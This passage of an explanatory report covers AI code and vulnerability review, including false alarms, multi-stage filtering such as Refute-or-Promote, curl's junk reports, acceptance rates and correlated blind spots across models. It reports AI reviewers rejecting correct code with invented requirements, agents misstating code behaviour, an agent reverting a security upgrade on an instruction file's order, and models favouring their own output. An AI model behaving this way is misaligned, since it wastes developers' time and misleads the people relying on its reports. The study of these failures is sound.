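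*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar imbalance in reviews of hardware designs, which engineers write as code. Twelve models each judged 228 modules against their specifications without running them. Half the modules were correct and half had a known bug. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for the older GPT-4.1.

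Mahmud read the mistaken rejections and found that some models had misapplied the rules of the hardware language. Others had invented requirements, for instance about timing, or objected to legal code because they considered its dialect improper. The standard instructions asked for a verdict and then a reason, and in 15 responses the model gave a verdict but then reached the opposite conclusion in its reasoning. Three models became 11 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they had to trace the logic before deciding, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules.

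False alarms are hard to recognise partly because they usually concern code that exists. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims AI agents made while repairing software. Only about one in nine of the confirmed faulty claims referred to a wrong or non-existent object. The most common error, a third of the total, was misstating how the existing code behaved. An auditor that makes this mistake cites a real file and line, so a developer has to work out what the code does before dismissing the finding.

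### Why rare defects lower precision

Even an auditor that is seldom wrong can produce mostly false alarms, because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a vulnerability could occur, and 10 of them have one. An auditor with a recall of 70% reports 7 of the 10. Suppose it also flags 2% of the 990 sound places, which adds about 20 false alarms. Only 7 of its roughly 27 findings are real, a precision of about 26%.

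Now add a second stage that examines every finding and rejects 90% of the false ones, along with 10% of the real ones.

| | After the auditor | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects reported | 7 | 6.3 |
| False alarms | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| Precision | 26% | 76% |
| Recall | 70% | 63% |

The developers now read about 8 findings instead of 27 and lose less than one real defect on average. A real filter may lose far more. When other agents debated its findings, Liu and Böhme's CREED lost more than half of the known vulnerabilities it had found.

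A third stage with the same rates would raise precision to 97% and lower recall to 57%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the second's. If both stages misread the code in the same way, the third would remove no further findings.

Precision also depends on how common defects are. If 100 of the 1,000 places were vulnerable, the auditor alone would have a precision of 80%. Tests with equal numbers of good and bad programs therefore overstate an auditor's precision when defects are rarer. In Mahmud's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught every buggy module and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones, so 88% of its rejections were right. With only 10 buggy modules in 1,000, the same error rates would produce about 131 false alarms and a precision of 7%.

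The same effect appears in Farrag's projections for short programs. If 30% of the programs are faulty instead of 10%, mistaken rejections fall from about a third of all rejections to 12%.

### Ways to filter findings

A second agent could be told to refute the finding that the clinic's new button lets a patient receive someone else's invoice by email. It would look for anything that stops the attack, such as a rule covering the whole website or a check in the file store.

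*Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes a false alarm that an agent refuted. A model had flagged a risk that text from a visitor's cookie could end up in a database query. The agent found that this could happen only if 7 × 18 + 106 came to 200 or less. The sum is 232, so the program always put a fixed phrase in the query, and the attack was impossible.

A refuter's task is to reject findings, so it has the opposite bias to the auditor and may dismiss a real vulnerability on a weak argument.

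*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that an auditor's report can bias the model that judges it, and that invented details are hard to spot without checking the program. A team can instead give the reviewer only the code and the claim, in this case that a signed-in patient can get another patient's invoice by email. The reviewer then has to trace the route to `emailInvoice` itself and may notice a check that the auditor overlooked.

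Asking the same model the same question again removes few errors. Mahmud had each of three models judge every module five times and took the majority verdict. A model's five votes all agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, and majority voting did not improve accuracy. In Farrag's experiment, a second attempt reversed only 28 of 167 rejections of supposedly correct programs.

A critic from another model family may avoid mistakes that come from one developer's training, although different families share some errors. In Mahmud's test, a majority vote of three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model.

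#### Running the attack

The strongest evidence that a defect is real comes from carrying out the attack. A tester could create two patient accounts on a private copy of the clinic's website, sign in to one, and ask the site to email the other patient's invoice. If the invoice arrives, the vulnerability is real, even if reviewers have argued otherwise. After the developers add the `patientOwnsInvoice` check, the tester can repeat the request to see whether the repair works.

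A failed attack is weaker evidence because the tester may have sent the wrong request or used the wrong settings. The method in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* therefore lists any condition it could not test as unresolved. Even a successful run can mislead if it tests the wrong code. In Farrag's experiment, for example, the agent ran only its own repaired version.

Jin and Chen test a model's rejection of a program by using the repair the model proposes. Their filter runs the original and repaired programs on the same inputs. It withdraws the rejection if the two behave alike, or if the repair fails where the original works. In their study, this cut the share of correct programs rejected on one benchmark from 54.8% to 16.3%.

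In Farrag's repeat with newer models, the filter withdrew 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct programs. About half of those 62 were for programs in which Farrag later found real defects, so the filter may have discarded some justified complaints. It also withdrew 11 rejections of programs that the benchmark had correctly labelled faulty.

### Refute-or-Promote

In April 2026, Abhinav Agarwal published Refute-or-Promote, a method that combines all these filters. Working alone alongside a full-time job, Agarwal used it for 31 days on seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the written standard for C++. The targets were already in use, but a team could filter findings the same way before releasing new software.

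The method has four stages:

1. Several agents search different parts of the target and propose candidates.
2. Other agents try to disprove each candidate over several rounds. Some start without the earlier discussion, so that its conclusions do not sway them.
3. An agent tests the surviving candidates by running code, where there is code to run.
4. A model from another family criticises what remains. Agarwal used Claude for most of the work and OpenAI's Codex as the outside critic.

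The agents proposed about 171 candidate defects, and the process rejected roughly 79% of them before Agarwal reported anything to the projects. Agarwal worked out that total afterwards, and the method changed along the way. On two libraries, lcms2 and wolfSSL, Agarwal kept count during the work and used a settled version of the method, which rejected 83% of 30 candidates.

| Result | Number | Response from outside |
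|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities with a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability | 4 | Two in libfuse, one in lcms2 and one in OpenSSL |
| Security fixes without a CVE number | 8 | Merged, though Agarwal marks one as disputed |
| Defect in the C++ standard | 1 | Accepted into the working draft |
| Editorial corrections to the C++ standard | 5 | Merged |
| Compiler bugs | 3 | Reported to the GCC and Microsoft compiler teams |
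| Correction to the QUIC internet standard | 1 | Under review |
| Breaches of a US cryptography standard | At least 1 | Under confidential disclosure |

Acceptance by maintainers is much better evidence that a defect is real than a model's verdict. Agarwal says all the results were judged by whether outsiders accepted them, but the QUIC correction and the breaches of the cryptography standard were still waiting for a decision.

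#### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Agarwal's first campaign against OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used more than 80 agents and produced a claim that its code for encrypted messages was vulnerable to a "padding oracle" attack. In this attack, the attacker intercepts an encrypted message and sends altered copies to a program that can decrypt it. If the program responds differently when a copy has the right internal format, the attacker can gradually work out the message's contents.

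All ten agents assigned to the claimed flaw, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, confirmed it. Agarwal also says that more than 80 agents endorsed it, although only ten reviewed it directly.

A fresh session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker could not tell them apart. The agents had assumed that any correctly formatted copy would yield the real key. The original message does, but an altered copy yields a wrong key and then fails a later integrity check, just as a badly formatted copy does.

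The extra reviewers did not help because they all made the same assumption. Similarly, with wolfSSL, three agents misread the byte order in the same way until an agent that had not seen their discussion corrected them.

After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a test for every security finding. Tests can also be wrong. One test for wolfSSL was supposed to detect a secret value leaking from the library, but it instead detected a value the test itself had calculated.

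Agarwal credits the improved method with finding a real OpenSSL vulnerability in a second campaign. An attacker could make a program run out of memory by flooding it with messages that each made it store a reply. OpenSSL (2026) rated the flaw moderate and credited Agarwal with the report and suggested fix. But OpenSSL says the flaw was reported on 18 March, while Agarwal says the second campaign began on 29 March. If both dates are right, the discovery isn't evidence that compulsory testing improved the results.

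#### The lcms2 flaw that every reviewer rejected

The opposite mistake happened with lcms2, a colour-management library. One of its functions calculates the size of a table by multiplying several dimensions. If the product is too large for the computer's number format, it wraps round to a smaller number. NVD's *CVE-2026-41254 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the function checked for this only after multiplying, when the product could already have wrapped.

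The reviewing agents unanimously rejected the finding, reasoning that an attack would need at least 174 megabytes of data and that there was no plausible way to deliver it. Agarwal overrode them, and another agent searched for dimensions that would trigger the flaw with less data. It found a trigger of 4.8 kilobytes.

The reviewers had rejected the finding because an attack looked too difficult, but nobody had tested that claim either. A team that requires a test before accepting a finding could also require one before dismissing a serious finding as impractical to exploit.

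#### What the results can't show

Agarwal, who has expertise in the field, chose the targets and guided the work, which nobody else has repeated. The agents found none of the vulnerabilities without human direction, and Agarwal left some decisions to a person, such as overruling a wrong rejection.

Agarwal also never removed a single stage to measure its effect. On libfuse, for example, Codex found three bugs that the Claude agents had missed and problems in 3 of 19 proposed repairs. It may have caught these because it was trained differently, or because any extra review would have caught them.

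Nobody measured recall for either the initial search or the filters. The 79% rejection rate does not show how many rejected candidates were real defects. The lcms2 flaw is one known case, and there may be others that nobody recovered.

### What false alarms cost the people who receive them

Checking reports is most burdensome for people who never asked for an audit. The team behind curl, a free tool for transferring data, began paying outsiders for vulnerability reports in April 2019. According to CoClaw, a website that summarises the project's announcements, the programme found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000.

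By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person security team typically spent 30 minutes to three hours each on a report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several ways to discourage bad reports. LWN reports that a form asking about AI use worked for three or four submissions before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project shut the programme down on 1 February 2026 because it was receiving so many junk reports.

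AI had also helped the project. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

After curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March 2026, Stenberg found that the junk reports had stopped. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, but the share of reports confirmed had risen to 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024. Better models may explain part of the change, but so may the end of the payments, which had encouraged speculative reports.

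Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, so the work did not get lighter. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying the team received more than one a day, typically long and detailed. Most still did not describe a vulnerability, although more of them than before identified ordinary bugs. Even real findings can waste time when several people send the same one, as when four separate reporters sent OpenSSL the same flaw between March and May.

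A false alarm can also damage the program if the author model acts on it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a project that had upgraded a component to fix a critical vulnerability. A teammate wrongly blamed the upgrade for a failed build, and an instruction file contained an order to restore the old version. Running in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 read the security record and kept the upgrade, but the same model reversed it when running in OpenCode, another coding tool.

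Farrag ran the repairs that reviewers proposed for programs that were probably already correct. Of 121 such repairs, 35 failed the tests or did not run.

### How deployed reviewers trade recall for precision

A tool that raises too many false alarms may lose its users. OpenAI automatically reviews every pull request within the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that its reviewer accepts slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. They describe the value of showing a finding with a formula:

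*value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 30 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. At a precision of 26%, the team loses an average of about 37 minutes per finding. At 76%, it saves about 8 minutes per finding.

Reporting a vulnerability is worthwhile at either precision if dealing with it after release would take 100 hours. A team might therefore want few interruptions during everyday review but ask the reviewer to report weaker suspicions in the last audit before releasing a payment system. Trębacz and colleagues let users adjust this balance by changing the reviewer's instructions.

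OpenAI faced the same choice with CriticGPT, its 2024 AI reviewer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that the company could adjust how aggressively CriticGPT looked for problems. A more aggressive search missed fewer bugs but reported more imaginary ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) notes that long critiques covering many points typically score higher on measures similar to recall. An auditor chosen for recall alone may therefore just be one that reports a lot.

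Better access to the program can improve both recall and precision. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that when it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

### What an acceptance rate shows

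Companies rarely know which findings in daily use are correct, so they often measure how developers respond. At OpenAI, developers changed the code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive, but developers who ignored a comment may not have reacted.

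*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for CodeRabbit, a popular AI review tool. The study covered 31,073 CodeRabbit comments on open-source pull requests up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The researchers classified 297 responses by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest, after finding that its classifications matched theirs fairly well.

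In 42% of the rejected comments, the suggestion was valid but did not suit the developer, who might have chosen a simple solution for a prototype. Another 43% were false alarms, which made up about a quarter of all the comments in the study. In one, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would load data forever, but the server already controlled when the loading stopped.

The study covered only comments that a developer had answered, fewer than one in ten of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit left in these projects. Developers may have acted on the rest without replying, or ignored them. The acceptance rate for all the comments could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if no unanswered comment led to a change, to 94%, if all of them did.

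*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites figures from Google and the appliance maker Beko that look very far apart, but the two companies count different events.

| Company or tool | Response counted | Comments included | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | The author changed the code | Comments from the AI reviewer | 52.7% |
| CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepted the suggestion | Comments with a reply | 36.4% |
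| Beko | The comment ended up marked as resolved | Automated comments | 73.8% |
| Google | The author applied an edit suggested by AI | All reviewers' comments | 7.5% |

Google's 7.5% is a share of all comments, including any for which the AI offered no edit, so it does not mean that developers rejected the other suggestions.

Some companies use "precision" to mean the share of an AI reviewer's suggestions that developers incorporate. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines it this way for the company's own reviewer. This differs from the share of suggestions that are correct, because a developer may apply a harmless but unnecessary edit when that is quicker than arguing, or reject a correct finding because the repair can wait.

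Acceptance shows that developers found a comment worth acting on, which helps a team decide whether a reviewer is too noisy. But *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* points out that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing a defect are separate outcomes. For a vulnerability, the team can check the repair by running the attack before and after the change.

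An acceptance rate also does not measure recall, since a vulnerability the auditor misses produces no comment to accept or reject. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review with no findings as a guarantee of safety.

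## Whether a second model sees what the first one missed

The usual way to catch vulnerabilities that one auditor missed is to have another auditor look. This helps less if both tend to miss the same defects.

### Four kinds of independence

An auditor can be independent of the author model, or of another auditor, in four ways.

| What differs | Problem it is meant to cure | Example at the dental clinic |
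|---|---|---|
| Session | The author model's reasons make its choices look sound | The auditor never reads the argument that a sign-in check is enough |
| Model family | A model may have the same gaps when it reviews as when it writes | A model from another developer audits the code |
| Information | The evidence of a defect is somewhere the auditor can't see | The auditor also receives the rule about bills that an insurer has paid |
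| Instruction | The auditor is looking for a different kind of problem | One auditor looks for attacks by patients, another for attacks by staff |

One argument for using a fresh session comes from experiments by Ken Tsui, cited in Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. Tsui measured an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across 14 open-source models that do not reason step by step.

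Giving the reviewer different information can help even if the model stays the same, and in Farrag's experiment the original conversation helped. But that conversation also contains the author model's justifications, which a fresh session is partly meant to exclude.

One fresh session reviewed a draft of Song's own paper and found 15 errors. A later session, told to concentrate on the references, found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of 15 entries, all of which the earlier session had passed.

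### The chance that both auditors miss a defect

Let *m₁* and *m₂* be the shares of defects that two auditors miss. The correlation *ρ* measures how far their misses coincide. It is zero if the misses are unrelated, and 1 if both auditors miss exactly the same defects. The share that both miss is:

*m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))*

The first term is the share that both would miss by chance. The second adds the effect of the correlation, scaled by how much each auditor's results vary from defect to defect. If each auditor misses 40 of 100 defects, the results are:

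| Correlation | Both auditors miss | Second auditor adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

If the two auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second auditor is half as useful as it would be if their misses were unrelated.

The formula also shows that a weaker auditor can be as useful as a stronger one. If the first auditor misses 40% of defects and the second misses 70% independently of the first, both miss 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. The result is the same if the second auditor misses only 40% but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. The weaker auditor may, however, raise more false alarms.

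### Why separate work can fail in the same places

Engineers studied this problem long before AI could write software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the versions run side by side and vote on each answer. The vote is reliable only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions meet this condition.

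Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. One version from California failed 97 times, and on 94 of those inputs a version from Virginia failed too.

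The students had been told not to discuss the work, but some made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees. When asked which parts were hardest, the students gave similar answers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

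Knight and Leveson also warn that their result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The question has become practical again because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

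Differences in difficulty between defects can alone produce a large correlation between what two auditors miss. Suppose a program has 100 easy defects and 100 hard ones, and two auditors, working independently, each find 80% of the easy defects and 10% of the hard ones. Each misses 110 of the 200 defects. If every defect were equally likely to be missed, both auditors would miss about 60 of the same defects. Instead, they both miss 85 on average, 4 easy and 81 hard, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Switching to a different model family can remove this part of the correlation only if the new model finds different defects hard.

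### Whether models share blind spots

Models can be biased towards their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all now long outdated. Each model compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by the other models, and tended to favour its own. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work better, their preference for it grew.

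On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. A team can avoid this effect by not telling the auditor which model wrote the code.

A model may also prefer its own work because the work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this explains much of the preference in capable models. The unjustified preference appeared mainly on tasks the model had done badly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more biased when they made one. This is a concern for audits, which matter most when the author model has made a mistake. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the bias.

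Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus the 33% expected from random choice. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

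Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that two of the best current models may be less independent than you would expect from models with different developers.

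The 60% figure measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The correlation in the formula above depends instead on how often both models fail together. An auditor that misses a vulnerability doesn't report it, so there are no different wrong answers to compare. Kim's result is a reason to expect that auditors share blind spots, but it doesn't show how many.

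### Testing a fresh session

Song tested several kinds of independence in 2026. All the experiments used the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model also planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all. In a tutorial on website sign-in, for example, the code used the same secret key for two kinds of access token that should have had separate keys.

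In the first experiment, published in March, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work under four conditions. The table includes F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session with only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
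| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song originally concluded from the first of three runs that a fresh session was better than all the alternatives, but it did not rank first in the other two.

Song later checked the records and found that, in one of the three runs of the single same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the results files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them and excluded the run. The fresh session's lead over a single same-session review then shrank to 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The lead would have been statistically significant with the suspect run included, so the comparison remains unresolved.

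The fresh session was still reliably better than a second review in the same session. Even this comparison is slightly flawed, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean. The scoring software matched the reviews against Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the fresh sessions too low.

The fresh session scored slightly higher than a single same-session review only because its precision was higher. Its recall was slightly lower, so the experiment provides no evidence that a fresh session finds more of the defects.

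### Reviewing the same work again

A team could also review the same work more than once. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, compared a single review in a fresh session with three ways of adding a second review. In one, the second reviewer received questions that the first review had raised about the work. In another, it also received answers to those questions, written in a separate session. In the third, it received only the work.

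| Review | Findings per piece of work | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second review started afresh | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

The scores are higher than in the first experiment mainly because Song improved the scoring software's handling of Korean, so the two sets of figures can't be compared.

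Song concludes that one review is best, because every second review lowered F1. In the table, recall rose from 53% with one review to between 59% and 62% with two, although Song's October paper says that repeated rounds did not improve it. But the fresh second review added about ten false alarms for every new error it found.

A team that reads every finding by hand might reasonably stop after one review, but a team that can easily filter out false alarms might prefer the extra recall from a second. Repeating errors that the first review had found also lowered the second reviews' F1 scores, and merging the lists would remove those repeats.

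The results also show that two reviews by the same model miss many of the same errors. The first review found 53% of the planted errors, and adding a fresh second review raised this to 62%. If both reviews were equally good and their misses unrelated, together they would have found about 78%. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.65 between their misses.

In Song's early tests, when the second reviewer could read the questions and answers, it often criticised the answers instead of the work. Telling it to focus on the work reduced these comments only slightly.

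### Adding a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) added reviewers from other companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. The main comparison used two reviews in each case, all in fresh sessions that received only the work under review.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

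But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In the mixed pair, it found 64 errors by itself, while Claude found 56. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from using a different model and how much from using a better one.

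Claude's three runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison used some of the better runs. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

In the main mixed pair, 35 errors were found by both reviewers, 50 by only one and 65 by neither. If the misses had been unrelated, the two reviewers would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.31, lower than the 0.65 for repeated reviews by Claude, though the comparison is rough because the scoring software was different.

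Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer only slightly raised the share of errors found, from 56.7% to 58.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, found 20% of the errors when it had the original request and 24% without it.

The best reviewer depended on the kind of work. Claude had the highest F1 on the programs, at 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the original request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, all the outside models scored higher than Claude. Each group had only ten pieces of work, and Song did not test whether the differences were reliable.

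Song estimates that gaps in the outside models' knowledge caused about 9% of their false alarms. In most of these cases, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature from the author model's developer did not exist.

#### Limits of planted errors

Song's experiments tested errors of many kinds, most of which were not vulnerabilities. The scoring software could also credit a finding for pointing to the right line, even if it described a different problem. Nobody checked the software's decisions by hand.

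Planted errors may also understate the benefit of using a different model. An author model is most likely to overlook a mistake that comes from something it doesn't know or consider, but Claude planted these errors in places where it had already written the work correctly.

Song ran a partial check on older data, using mistakes that models had made naturally. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised recall by only 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The models dated from early 2024 and had to judge whole answers instead of locating defects, so this check is also inconclusive.

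#### Changing the model or the instruction

In a smaller test, Song compared changing the model with changing the instruction. Three leading models each audited two open-source code libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and a software architect. On average, 23% of the distinct findings from two audits appeared in both when the same model changed viewpoint, compared with 15% when different models took the same viewpoint.

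Changing the model therefore produced more varied findings than changing the instruction. But Song did not check whether the findings were real, and different false alarms from each model would also lower the overlap. A team with access to only one model could start by changing the instruction, which takes almost no effort.

### The Echo study

In November 2026, the security company Echo announced that three leading models had audited the same code and reported almost entirely different problems. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Echo's press release (*Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities*, IT Business Net, 2026). Echo benefits from the conclusion that one model is not enough, because it sells Echo Frontier, a service that uses several models to search for vulnerabilities.

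*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models searched the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, with the same search instructions and checking process. They produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues.

| Models that reported the issue | Issues | Share |
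|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 83% |
| Two | 20 | 17% |
| All three | 1 | 1% |

Agreement between the models was poor evidence that a finding was real. Before the filtering, the three models had eight findings in common, and Echo rejected seven of them. A team that kept only unanimous findings would have lost 120 of the 121 issues that Echo kept.

For *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, Smith (2026) interviewed Echo researcher Yuval Saggie about one flaw that only Mythos found. The flaw lets an attacker crash a service with 512 bytes of data. GLM-5.3 missed it because it never opened that part of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol read the code but searched it for a different kind of attack. A second run of either model might have taken another route and found the flaw, so these misses don't show that a different model was necessary.

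#### How severe the issues were

The models rated 55 of the 121 issues High or Critical. Echo tried to exploit each of these, with the following results:

- 31 were as serious as High
- 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had claimed
- 13 did not work

Echo's press release says that 26% of the findings, or 31 of 121, held up as High or Critical. The 121 include 66 that no model had rated so highly. Saggie told Smith that a fairer measure is 56%, or 31 of the 55 that at least one model had rated High or Critical.

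The models also disagreed about severity. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw Critical and Mythos rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it Low based on its tests.

GLM-5.3 wrote the attacks that Echo used to test all three models' findings, although Echo considered it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 findings that failed this test may therefore be real vulnerabilities for which GLM-5.3 wrote a poor attack.

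The searches cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. Mythos had the most findings pass Echo's checks overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one project. For the price of one search with Mythos, a team could run GLM-5.3 about 14 times. Echo ran each model only once per project, so its results can't show whether those repeated GLM-5.3 searches would find more than the single Mythos search.

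### Estimating how many issues remain

The overlap between auditors' findings can also give a rough idea of how many issues none of them found. Software engineers borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist might catch 50, mark them and put them back. If 10 of the next 40 fish caught have marks, the marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which gives an estimate of 200.

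If two auditors find mostly the same defects in a piece of software, few others probably remain, but if their lists barely overlap, there are likely to be many more.

With three or more auditors, a team can use an estimator devised by the statistician Anne Chao:

*total ≈ D + ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2f₂)*

Here *D* is the number of distinct issues, *t* is the number of auditors, *f₁* is the number of issues that exactly one auditor found, and *f₂* is the number that exactly two found. Echo's counts give:

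*121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288*

On this estimate, the three models together missed about 167 issues, more than they found.

#### Why the true number could be higher

The estimate assumes that every defect is equally easy to find. If some are much harder, the auditors keep finding the same easy ones, and their overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. In the earlier example with 100 easy and 100 hard defects, each auditor finds 90 and they share 65. The method used for the fish would estimate about 125 defects, when there are 200. Chao's estimator is therefore usually treated as a lower bound.

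Song's experiment shows the same effect in a case where the true number of errors was known. Claude found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Assuming the models find errors independently, the estimated total is about 102, but there were 150.

Real vulnerabilities vary greatly in difficulty. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* discusses a test in which the security company AISLE gave eight models hints about known flaws. All eight identified one flaw, but only one model fully worked out another.

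#### Why the estimate could be too high

False alarms can push the estimate up, because often only one model reports them. If 30 of the 100 issues that only one model reported to Echo were not real, the estimate would fall from 288 to about 173. Counting one defect twice because two models described it differently would also inflate the estimate. Echo tried to exploit only the 55 most serious issues, so many of the rest could be false alarms.

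The estimate can also be too high if the auditors search different parts of the program. If one auditor reads only the clinic's billing code and another reads only its sign-in code, they will share no findings, even if each finds everything in its own part. In Echo's study, GLM-5.3 did not open one part of a project, which suggests that this happened there to some extent.

Combining the three projects has the opposite effect. Adding up a separate estimate for each project would give the same total or a higher one, because a project where the models rarely agreed would raise the total more if estimated separately. But separate estimates would be less stable, because each would rest on only a few shared issues.

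The figure of 288 could be too high or too low, so it is not a reliable count of the vulnerabilities in those projects. It is still a good reason not to assume that three audits have found nearly everything.

### How models can err alike but report different defects

Kim's study suggests that models make similar mistakes, while Echo's suggests that they find different vulnerabilities. Both can be true because the studies measure different things. Kim looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and Echo looked at issues that at least one model had found, which leaves out any issue that all three models missed.

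When auditors find only a small share of the defects, their lists will differ even if their misses are correlated. The table shows what happens if two auditors each find 100 of 1,000 defects.

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find | 10 | 19 | 55 |
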